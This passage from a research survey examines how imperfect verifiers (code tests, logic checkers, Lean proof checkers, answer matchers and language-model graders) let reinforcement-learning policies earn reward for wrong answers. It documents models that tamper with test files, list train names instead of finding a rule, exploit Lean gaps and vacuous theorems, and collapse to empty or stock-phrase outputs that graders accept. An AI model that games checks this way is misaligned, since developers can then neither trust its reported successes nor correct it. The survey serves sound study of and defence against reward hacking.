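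The bound is less reassuring because training improved the models so little. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, or roughly two points overall, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. The experiment rules out a large harm in absolute terms, but using the original tests could still have reduced the gain from training substantially.

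Before training, Zhang also ran an audit that needed little compute. It sampled 16 programs per problem from each untrained model and computed the fraction of passing programs that failed the added tests, which is the starting policy's q on that problem. This fraction predicted well where accepted errors would occur. In the Qwen runs, its rank correlation with the wrong share during training was 0.80, and controlling for problem difficulty barely changed this. On the 77 training problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were accepted errors, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

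Failing an added test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because the added tests contain mistakes too. Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 accepted errors from the Qwen runs under written rules. About 48% were real errors (95% interval 36% to 61%). The others included correct programs that an added test rejected, cases where the test input was invalid, and programs that ran out of time. The share of real errors was 69% under an earlier set of rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

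| | Qwen | deepseek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the audit with the wrong share in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Wrong share on flagged problems minus the rest | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Accepted errors that were really wrong | 48% | 45% | 63% |
| Wrong share over 400 steps | flat | slight fall | flat |

Zhang checked the Llama errors least thoroughly, so the 63% may be too high.

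### A flat q, and what theory predicts

The reported rates are consistent with the identities from earlier sections. In the Qwen runs, the original tests accepted about 58.8% of all responses and φ was 8.8%, so q, which is φ divided by the acceptance rate, was about 15%. Zhang once describes the 8.8% as a share of rewarded responses, but it fits the other figures only as a share of all responses. Counting only responses that were really wrong lowers q to about 7%.

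q stayed roughly constant, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. When q is constant, success rises in proportion to acceptance, so a model can still improve by training on tests that accept some wrong solutions.

Exact optimisation with a KL penalty keeps q constant on each prompt, although Zhang used no penalty. Rad and colleagues' theory, which assumes random errors, predicts that wrong answers disappear when the verifier is better than chance, but only the deepseek runs drifted in that direction. Under the softmax gradient, an error gains probability relative to the correct answers if the policy repeats it more often than any single correct answer. Zhang's errors were too varied for this. On the problem where the most errors persisted, all 55 programs that were actually wrong were different.

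The models may also have seen each problem too rarely to learn errors that its tests miss. Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 responses per run, or about 26 per training problem (roughly three groups of eight). If an error earns reward on only one problem, training can reinforce it directly only when that problem comes up.

The errors did influence the updates. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was an accepted error, so all the positive advantage went to errors. Zhang tracked this share in new runs of 800 steps, with three seeds each for the deepseek and Llama models, and found no increase. The deepseek runs had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama runs were less informative because they had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run.

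Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. To test this, Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models on 11 problems with lasting errors and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. On nine of the problems, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' accepted errors.

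This preprint has one author, Zhang, who discloses that language models ran the experiments and drafted the text. The experiments cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on programs of a few lines, and Zhang makes no claim beyond that scale.

### A logic checker that accepts lists

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where exploitation did grow. Its tasks describe a set of trains, some heading east and some west. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker only tests whether the answer gives each of these trains the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a rule.

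To identify answers that list names instead of stating a rule, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and check the same answer again. Only a real rule still works after the renaming.

They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker as the reward and one with the renaming check. In the first run, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250, after which the original checker's reward kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off. By the end, the two scores were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. If each response earned either nothing or the full reward, φ had reached about 35%. In the run rewarded by the renaming check, the gap stayed close to zero.

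This is good evidence that the incomplete check caused the behaviour, although it comes from only one run with each checker. The success rate levelled off but did not collapse, so the loss was the further progress the model might have made.

Released models gave similar answers. GPT-5 nano passed with a list on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, while the larger GPT-5 did so on only one. In 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini produced no such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues found none from models that they believe were not trained with RLVR, and conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR-trained models. This evidence is weaker than that from the training runs, because they have to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two of the three Olmo models known to have had RLVR training also produced no lists. The third, Olmo 3.1 32B, had a longer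 RLVR phase than its predecessor and produced 13.

### When the policy can alter the tests

In the training tasks, the model could not access the checker. Other researchers have deliberately given a model this access to see whether it learns to use it.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle and its tests are in two files, and the model can change both, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with either file. A separate check, not used in training, records whether the model solved the original puzzle.

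When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO alone, two learned to tamper and the rest got better at the puzzle. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before running GRPO. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of these had passed by tampering. That was enough to change the outcome for several models. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not tampered under GRPO alone, now tampered on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation, though Llama 3.1 8B still didn't learn to tamper.

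Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters access to the tests for programming problems. They emphasize that this setup is a stress test, not a typical one. The models tried to replace the tests from the first step but mostly failed, because their own solutions didn't pass the replacements either. For about the next 15 steps, they went back to solving the problems without tampering. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with ones that couldn't fail, and this soon became their main behavior. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds. Gupta and Joshi report that one of the models, Phi-4-mini, ended with a tampering rate of 99.9% and a pass rate of 1.2%.

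Neither experiment shows how often this happens in ordinary training. In 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in production training environments. Khalifa and colleagues cite that study as documenting the same kind of test tampering, and Rajan cites it as finding that reward hacking learned in such environments generalises to broader misalignment.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked the reward in 37.5% of cases on coding problems that had no honest solution, and in 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These rates show that reward hacking remains common in newer models when they have no other way to pass, but they don't indicate φ on ordinary tasks, where honest success is possible.

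### Why exploitation grew in some runs and not others

Access to the checker is the most obvious difference between the tampering experiments and Zhang's. It can't be the whole explanation, because the model that Helff and colleagues trained had no access and still learned to pass without finding a rule. Access does make more exploits possible. When Wu and Tang trained the same models without it for comparison, tampering was impossible.

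The best-tested explanation for the tampering is that correct answers earn too little reward on hard tasks. When Wu and Tang replaced their medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly to the end. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and still returned to tampering. Wu and Tang then kept the problems the same and limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. Both models took up tampering sooner when the limit was lower. This fits the softmax gradient, which favours the more common accepted answer.

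Evidence from finished models also links cheating to harder tasks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, 458 of 498 lists came from the harder half of the tasks, although a single model, GPT-5 nano, wrote about three quarters of them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three games with adjustable difficulty, and most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. Zhang's accepted errors were different, because once the audit had measured how leaky a problem's tests were, the problem's difficulty barely helped predict how many errors the tests would reward.

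Khalifa and colleagues directly tested reachability, meaning how readily the policy produces an exploit, by fine-tuning three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% had passed by tampering. With more such examples, tampering started earlier in GRPO, and in two of the three models it also levelled off at a higher rate. This matches the experiments with planted phrases, where common triggers did more damage than rare ones. But *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 training runs on programming problems, found that a model's initial tendency to hack was not enough to predict when hacking would take off. The timing also depended on chance and on the training recipe. Hacking began sooner with more responses per prompt, and moving from easy problems to hard ones made it worse.

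The model could certainly produce Zhang's errors, since they made up about 15% of rewarded programs from the start. But the errors may have lacked a common method. A model that has learned to list names or replace tests can do it on every task, so every update that rewards the behaviour strengthens it everywhere. A program that mishandles negative numbers helps on one problem and is useless on the next. This may well be the most important difference, but none of these experiments varied it alone.

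The length of training explains less than one might expect. Tampering rose sharply after about 25 steps in Wu and Tang's runs and within 100 in those of Khalifa and colleagues, and the lists appeared around step 250. Zhang saw no growth in errors over 800 steps. However, steps aren't comparable between experiments, and Zhang's models trained on each problem only about six times even in the longer runs. It is still unknown whether errors of Zhang's kind grow in larger models or on longer programs.

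### Repairing the tests

Tests added to fix this problem can also be wrong. Rajan asked a language model to write tests that would block known exploits. Of the 105 that ran to a clear result, 65 failed when run on the official fix. Using such a test as a reward would replace a false positive with a false negative.

Running each new test on the official fix catches this mistake, but it doesn't catch a test that both the official fix and the exploit pass. Rajan also had a language model judge whether the new tests worked. In the run without the check against the official fix, the model judged seven of eight tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later version keeps a test only if the official fix passes it and the wrong fix fails it. This version produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes that Rajan had found in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data.

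A test that blocks one known exploit may still miss others. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version, and on 23 of them a wrong patch still passed the tests.

Many tests are too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, another training set, and found 1,091 whose tests reject a valid alternative fix. The usual cause is a requirement that the tests enforce but the task description omits, so the repair adds it to the description and normally leaves the tests unchanged. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit. Tests added to catch more wrong patches could easily reject more valid ones too.

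Accepted errors tend to cluster, which makes them easier to reduce. In Zhang's experiment, repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half of these errors, though for some of these problems the added tests were at fault. The programs written during training also make a good second audit, and they exposed leaks in 74 problems that the first audit had cleared. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes searching for leaks before training by fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many generated responses to find wrong ones that it accepts.

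Repairs to the tests vary in how much they improve the trained model. Zhang's stricter tests removed the 8.37 points of inflated reward but improved performance on new problems by only 0.20 points. For the train puzzles, the renaming check removed an exploit that would otherwise have taken over a third of the reward scale. Rajan also cites Arctic-SWE, a 2026 project that strengthened the tests in three sets of repository tasks and reported better training results.

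## Proof checkers and wrongly stated theorems

A proof covers every case, while tests check a program on only some inputs, so proof checkers are the strongest candidate for an exact reward. Many developers who train language models to write proofs use Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems.

### What Lean's kernel certifies

In Lean, a theorem is a type, and a proof of it is a term (an expression) of that type. For example, a proof that n + 0 = n for every natural number n is a function that takes any n and returns a proof of the equation for that n. People usually build such terms with tactics rather than writing them by hand. Tactics are commands, such as "simplify" or "use induction", that Lean runs to build the term. A small program called the kernel then uses fixed rules to check whether the term has the theorem's type.

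The kernel rejects any faulty term that a buggy tactic builds, so nobody has to trust the tactics or the person or model that chose them.

This guarantee covers only the formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that people must validate everything before and after the kernel by other means. A false positive can enter in three places:

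- The kernel might accept a term that does not have the stated type.
- The software around the kernel might count a proof as complete when the kernel has not checked it, or has checked it only under extra assumptions.
- The formal statement might not express the intended problem.

### Soundness and extra axioms

An error in the kernel could let somebody prove a contradiction, from which every other statement follows. Logicians call such an error a soundness bug. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published what looked like one. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean accepting a tiny, obviously senseless proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

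Lean has both a logical definition of each function and compiled code that runs faster. For one function that extracts substrings, the definition and the compiled code gave different results in an extreme case. Proofs in Lean can rely on the compiled code, so Trail of Bits combined the two results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one.

The firm stresses that the kernel was not at fault. A proof that relies on compiled code uses an extra axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and here it listed the extra one beside the three standard ones. A verifier that allows only the standard three would have rejected the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that graders forbid or restrict this use of compiled code, because earlier bugs in it had also led to proofs of false statements.

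Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code, so models can already help find such defects. Lean's developers repaired it within five days. Trail of Bits also calls for more work on alternative kernels, such as lean4lean. If a verifier rechecks each proof with a second kernel, a false proof can pass only by exploiting an error that both kernels share.

### Proofs that never reached the kernel

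The best-documented failure of the surrounding software involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters to write Lean proofs, using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a verified proof and 0 otherwise. They evaluated the models in Lean 4.9.0. On PutnamBench, a set of 658 university competition problems, the large model solved 49, and the small model solved 13 that the large one had not. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill discovered by reinforcement learning, because the small model often used a technique with cardinal numbers (the sizes of sets) that did not appear in the large model's proofs.

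A day after the announcement, Lean users looked at the paper's two example proofs and found that both were incomplete (Zulip Chat Archive, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, 2025). Each proof relied on a command that searches Lean's library for a lemma to finish a step. When the command finds nothing, it marks the step as provisionally done so that the user can carry on, and Lean should then warn that the proof has a gap.

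In these proofs, the cardinal numbers caused a separate error that stopped Lean before it issued the warning or passed the theorem to the kernel. The grading software received no error message or warning, so it counted the proof as a success. Ammanamanchi and colleagues attribute at least three of the model's claimed proofs to this bug, which Lean's developers fixed in version 4.20.0. Two were the PutnamBench examples, and the third was for a problem in miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems.

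The effect on the miniF2F score was small. A search of the released solutions found the command in only one file, and a participant in a later discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025) expected the score to change by one solution. DeepSeek had not yet released its PutnamBench proofs, so the participants could not tell how many of the 13 extra solutions were real. The published scores are weak evidence that some were not. When the small model wrote out its reasoning before the proof, its best score rose from 75.0% to 82.0% on miniF2F and from 24.7% to 29.6% on ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises, but fell from 23 problems to 11 on PutnamBench. The model may have used the trick mainly when it answered directly, which would explain the reversal, although there could be other reasons.

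*LeanTree* (2025), a paper on proof search, suggests that the small model may have learned the exploit during training while the large one did not, and some of the Lean users thought so too. The training method allowed this if the training software had the same gap as the evaluation software, because every accepted proof earned the full reward. Ren and colleagues also added accepted proofs of previously unsolved problems to the fine-tuning data. Accepted errors make up the largest share of accepted responses on hard problems, as in the earlier example with two prompts.

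One Lean user reasonably objected that if a model had learned a way to pass almost any problem, it would surely have used it more than once on miniF2F. Others replied that training may have stopped too early for that. The trick also worked only when the second error occurred, which would have made it harder to learn.

The false positives are real, but the claim that reinforcement learning amplified them is a conjecture, because there is no count of how often the model used the command before, during and after training.

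The case also shows how hard it is to detect an incomplete proof from outside the kernel. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another proof by the 7-billion-parameter model that compiled and passed a scan for the word that marks a gap. Lean's list of axioms revealed the gap. But in a 2025 pre-release of Lean 4.19, that list showed no axioms for one unfinished theorem. When a user tried to apply the theorem in another proof, Lean reported an error because the kernel had no record of it.

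According to the Zulip Chat Archive discussion, exporting the proof and checking it with a separate program would have caught these cases. The Lean community has since released comparator, an evaluator that checks proofs against a conservative set of axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn, however, that it does not cover every such failure.

### A theorem that is true for the wrong reason

A sound kernel and careful software still cannot tell whether the formal statement is the right one. Suppose the problem is to show that if a and b are whole numbers with a − b < 0, then a² + b² > 2ab. A plausible translation is

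```
theorem squares (a b : ℕ) (h : a - b < 0) :
    a * a + b * b > 2 * a * b
```

ℕ is the set of natural numbers, which has no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The assumption h then requires a natural number below 0. No such number exists, so logicians would call the theorem vacuous. A one-line proof can use this contradiction without any algebra, and the same line would prove 1 = 2 under the same assumption.

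Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a subtler case in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem concerned an infinite word whose period, the smallest number of letters after which it repeats, is N. The formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period. That included zero, and every word matches itself when shifted by zero letters, so no word met the requirement.

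DeepSeek-Prover-V2 seems to have benefited from an error like this. In another discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a participant reported that the model had "proved" a wrongly translated miniF2F problem from its contradictory assumptions. The teams behind DeepSeek's model and a rival, Kimina-Prover, had both missed the error. The participant suggested that reinforcement learning may have taught the model to look for such errors, but one proof cannot establish that.

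A statement can also be consistent but too easy to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, resolved problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

These proofs are correct if the task is to prove the formal statement, but they are false positives if the task is to solve the problem the statement was meant to formalize. No improvement to the kernel would prevent these false positives.

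### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five collections of Lean problems. They wrote programs that look for risky patterns, such as a division whose denominator might be zero, and then try to prove that the problem cannot occur. If the proof attempt fails, the program reports a finding. Other programs look for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and axioms that assume the result.

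| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Mechanically proven faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original version | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244 to 488 each | 37 to 193 each | 0 to 13 each |
| All 13 versions audited | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

The total of 4,833 counts findings rather than wrong problems. Most findings are warnings, one problem can trigger several, and the same problem can appear in several versions of a benchmark. When a language model reviewed the warnings for ProverBench, it dismissed about a third of the findings, none of which was a confirmed fault. The 398 proven faults are much firmer evidence, but half of them (199) are axiom findings in ProverBench. The other 199 amount to about two per 100 problems.

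These programs miss faults of meaning, such as a dropped part of a question, so the number of proven faults is not an upper limit on the total either. Language models do not yet detect such faults reliably. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

The faults change scores in both directions:

| Fault | What a prover can do | Effect on the score |
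|---|---|---|
| Contradictory assumptions | prove any conclusion | inflates |
| Missing part of the conclusion | prove an easier theorem | inflates |
| An axiom that states the result | cite the axiom | inflates |
| False or unprovable statement | nothing, if the checker is sound | deflates |

Omitting part of a theorem's conclusion makes it easier to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that omissions typically have this effect, but omitting an assumption makes the theorem stronger, and it may become false. CombiBench once included a problem to prove that 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them, without the assumption that the points are distinct. That statement is false because all 997 points could coincide, leaving only one midpoint.

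Two provers solved none of 20 problems with proven faults. After the problems were corrected, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, so the faults had deflated their scores. Faults can also inflate scores. Pass rates on ProofNet fell after a separate group of researchers repaired statements that were too weak. The two effects can partly cancel, so a benchmark's overall score may look reasonable even if many of its problems are faulty.

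Unprovable and vacuous statements affect training differently. An unprovable statement wastes computing time but does no direct harm, since every response fails and GRPO makes no update. But if the grading software has a loophole, every accepted proof of such a statement is an exploit, so only exploits receive positive advantage. A vacuous statement rewards checking the assumptions for contradictions, a habit the model can apply to every problem. Helff and colleagues' model learned a similarly reusable habit of listing trains by name.

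### Translating answers into Lean

Most questions in mathematics do not come with a formal statement. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) still uses Lean as the verifier, to train a model without reference answers. The model answers a question several times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Other software translates the question and the candidate into a Lean statement and searches for a proof. If it finds one, every response with that answer earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0.

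Suppose that out of eight responses, five give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 20. If Lean verifies 12, the five responses earn the reward. If no proof is found, the answer may be wrong, or the software may have failed to translate or prove it, so a fallback rule assigns the rewards instead. The rule penalises the majority answer and rewards the others according to how common they are. The two responses of 15 then receive a positive reward and the five responses of 12 a negative one, however strong the penalty is.

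The fallback prevents training from reinforcing a popular but unverified answer, but it can reward a less popular answer that is also unverified. If the popular answer, 12, was correct and only the proof search failed, the fallback trains the model away from the correct answer.

Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for this pipeline, so the share q of its verified answers that were wrong was 15.5%. Since the kernel checks the proofs, most of the errors probably come from the translation. Chen and colleagues state the guarantee only for faithful translations.

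They nevertheless report that three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters reached about the same single-attempt accuracy as when trained on reference answers. One reason may be that the model in training can influence the verdict only through its final answer, since it writes neither the formal statement nor the proof. This leaves little room for it to learn a trick that gets wrong answers accepted on many problems. The precision could still rise or fall during training as the model proposes different answers.

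### How close to exact

The case for proof checkers is strongest when experts have settled the theorem's statement and a second program rechecks the proof. Trail of Bits mention that Anthropic has announced a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody could check the proof by reading it, but the theorem's statement is one line, and a mathematician can confirm in minutes that it matches Fermat's claim, provided the definitions behind it are standard.

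This gives proof checkers an advantage that tests lack. Suppose that the proof checking is sound and that a share m of the training problems have a statement that a prover can satisfy without solving the intended problem. Accepted errors can then occur only on those problems, so if training draws all problems equally often,

φ(π) ≤ m for every policy π

Unlike the bounds for audited responses, this bound has no coverage ratio. Experts need to check each formal statement only once, because their judgement does not depend on who proves it. If 1% of statements are faulty and there are no false negatives, accepted errors can add at most 100 to true regret over 10,000 rounds. The loss still grows linearly with the number of rounds, but slowly.

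A small m does not guarantee a small wrong share, though. The large DeepSeek model solved 7.4% of PutnamBench. If 1% of the benchmark's problems had been trivially provable and the model had solved them all, they would have made up more than an eighth of its successes.

The main obstacle is the number of statements. Hard theorems rarely yield a reward, so Ren and colleagues added problems that software had translated and turned the intermediate steps of a language model's proof sketches into new training theorems. Experts could not realistically read all of these. A developer can therefore choose a small set of trustworthy statements that yields few rewards, or a large set that yields more rewards but has an unknown m.

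Provers can help find the faults. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for writing formally verified software, an agent that suspects a faulty specification can submit a machine-checked proof that no program satisfies it, that the reference program violates it, or that several requirements conflict. Its developers used such proofs to correct errors that human reviewers had missed. These proofs don't help with a specification that is merely too weak, because a prover can satisfy it without any sign of trouble. *ProofGate*, an audit tool for published proofs, therefore scores how well the formal statement matches the informal one, in addition to checking for axioms, forbidden tactics and counterexamples.

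There is much less evidence on training than on benchmarks. An experiment like those of Zhang and of Helff and colleagues would train one copy of a prover on theorems with known faults and another on corrected versions, tracking φ throughout. Without such an experiment, we don't know how quickly a prover learns to seek out badly stated theorems, or whether it still does so after the statements are corrected.

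## Answer matchers and language-model graders

A grader compares a response with a reference answer and doesn't require a formal statement. Rule-based graders, or matchers, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Language-model graders more often accept wrong answers, and a policy can learn to produce the wrong answers they accept.

### What matchers get wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025; not the Huang who analysed best-of-N) tested three common matchers on the responses of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The questions came from four maths training sets and one set of general science questions. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct, and these agreed closely with the labels of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, or 1 − q, and recall is the share of correct answers that the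 matcher accepts.

| Matcher | Precision, maths | Recall, maths | Precision, science | Recall, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 1.00 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.86 to 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| HuggingFace | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

Recall falls because a correct answer can be written in many forms. In one case, the matcher rejected 45° when the reference was π/4, the same angle. Recall was also lower on the responses of stronger models, which solve harder questions whose answers are more complicated.

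*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes an audit that needs no human labels. The audit rewrites reference answers in ways that either preserve or change their meaning, so the type of rewrite determines the correct verdict. Gupta and Joshi report that four matcher configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that preserved meaning.

The audit also found a deterministic false positive. One matcher always accepts an answer that is off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more, and never does when the reference is smaller. For example, it accepts 20,001 for 20,000 but rejects 5,001 for 5,000. The cause is a relative tolerance, which allows an error in proportion to the reference. The threshold suggests that the tolerance is 0.01%. A developer who tested the matcher only on answers below 1,000 would never see the fault. A policy can exploit it only on questions with large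 numerical answers, and only with answers very close to the correct one, so the damage is probably limited.

Careless rules can be much worse. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* reports that a lax number matcher accepted 100 of 120 wrong maths answers. Requiring an explicitly marked final answer cut this to 28, and comparing numbers more strictly cut it to zero.

### Which way language-model graders err

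Cai and colleagues ran an answer matcher and a language-model grader on 500 competition problems from MATH. The matcher wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. The language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, a third of the total.

Some graders accept responses that contain no answer at all. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced whole responses with a blank, a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that often opens a solution. On average over ten such responses and five sets of questions, o1 accepted 6.0% of them, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and GPT-4o 14.6%, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6%.

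Some graders accept few wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. When Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the only grader, at least 94% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it missed 22% to 28% of the correct answers. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Multi-sub RM, a model trained for grading, accepted 1.1% of empty responses.

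### Training against a language-model grader

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of maths problems, sampling eight responses to each of 1,024 questions per step. A matcher graded each response, and a language model then regraded those the matcher rejected. This raises recall but does little to prevent false positives, because the matcher rejects nearly every wrong answer and so passes it to the language model. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 training questions to estimate the true reward. Huang and colleagues show one run per grader.

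| Language model added to the matcher | Precision and recall on answers the matcher rejected | Training reward compared with GPT-4o's | Best average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | close | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 and 0.49 | close | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned for grading | 0.73 and 0.62 | far higher after about step 450 | 55.6 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 and 0.78 | within 0.004 | – |

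Fine-tuning improved the grader's precision and recall but also led to the only failure in the table. The policy learned to answer with a single symbol or long gibberish. The fine-tuned grader accepted these responses, while the reward from GPT-4o fell steeply. The same grader failed on two other training sets, from about step 400 on maths problems and step 200 on general science questions. The science run's best score on a separate science benchmark was 35.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%.

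xVerify is a discriminative grader, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its run stayed healthy through step 550, and the policy's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, had risen to 21.7%, compared with 15.3% for the matcher alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that a grader's written reasoning gives a response something to steer. They also suggest that training on a yes-or-no decision teaches a grader to ignore superficial features.

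Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem by accident, in a training run where Qwen2.5-72B compared responses with reference answers. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of its outputs became the same stock phrase, which introduces a thought process without including any reasoning. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often such a collapse happens.

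Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, repeated their experiment enough times to give some idea of how often training collapses. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 MATH problems, using Qwen3-30B as the grader. They used ten random seeds, and each run had 500 steps and 8,000 responses. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Across both sets, 88% of the wrong answers the grader accepted were empty outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH the policies had settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps.

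A run counts as collapsed here if the grader accepted at least 200 wrong responses, or 2.5% of the responses in the run. Two of the three collapsed GSM8K runs had only 236 and 275. The third had 5,629, with 93% of its rewarded responses wrong, and the model ended up producing only empty outputs. Grading errors may not be the only cause of the short responses. Two of ten MATH runs with an improved grader also ended with very short responses, although that grader rejected almost all empty ones. Unstable training may sometimes produce empty outputs first, and a faulty grader then rewards them.

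Li and colleagues' results also complicate Huang and colleagues' explanation for xVerify. Qwen3-30B still accepted empty outputs when it gave one-word verdicts, with no written reasoning that a response could steer. Training for the grading task therefore probably matters more than the absence of written reasoning.

### Why error rates on fixed responses mislead

Li and colleagues also tested graders on fixed inputs. They searched the likely outputs of several language models for short strings that a grader accepts in place of an answer, then measured the share of questions on which at least one string passed. The table compares this share with the outcome of training the 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

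| Grader | MATH questions on which at least one string passed | Training runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | none |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 |
| General-Verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 |

General-Verifier had the best result on fixed inputs but failed in every training run. Most of the strings that pass Omni-Judge imitate chat formatting, and the policy never produced them. General-Verifier rejected these strings, but when a response broke off before reaching an answer, it sometimes supplied one in its own reasoning and then accepted the response. About half of all responses in its training runs were wrong but accepted.

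Other measurements of General-Verifier vary just as widely. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank response on 66.8% of MATH questions, but Li and colleagues tried the same ten empty responses and found that it almost never accepted them. The two groups may have used different prompts or extracted the verdict differently. Huang and colleagues used General-Verifier alongside a matcher to train a 7-billion-parameter policy and did not report any exploitation.

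An error rate is an average over the responses in the test set, so it can be low even when a grader often errs on a rare kind of response. On 500 ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-72B and Multi-sub RM both agreed well with human judgments, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The two graders differed greatly in how often they accepted empty responses, but the ordinary responses included too few empty ones to affect kappa.

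After the policy collapsed, 94% of its outputs were one stock phrase. On Zhao and colleagues' five question sets, Qwen2.5-72B accepted that phrase between 67% and 91% of the time. If it accepted the phrase at the same rates in training, φ was at least 63% to 86%. Testing the grader on ordinary responses could not have ruled this out, because the coverage bound on φ is useful only if the policy's later outputs were already fairly common in the test set.

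A grader's error rate can also change without any exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that had no reference answers and rejected fewer wrong responses as the model writing them became stronger, with the rejection rate falling from 68% to 17%. They note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs.

A deliberate search for exploits shows what a grader would accept, but not what a policy will produce. In the study by Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning the grader cut the share of gibberish answers it accepted from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet the policy still learned to write gibberish. The original grader accepted many of the study's test attacks, but the policy trained against it did not exploit them.

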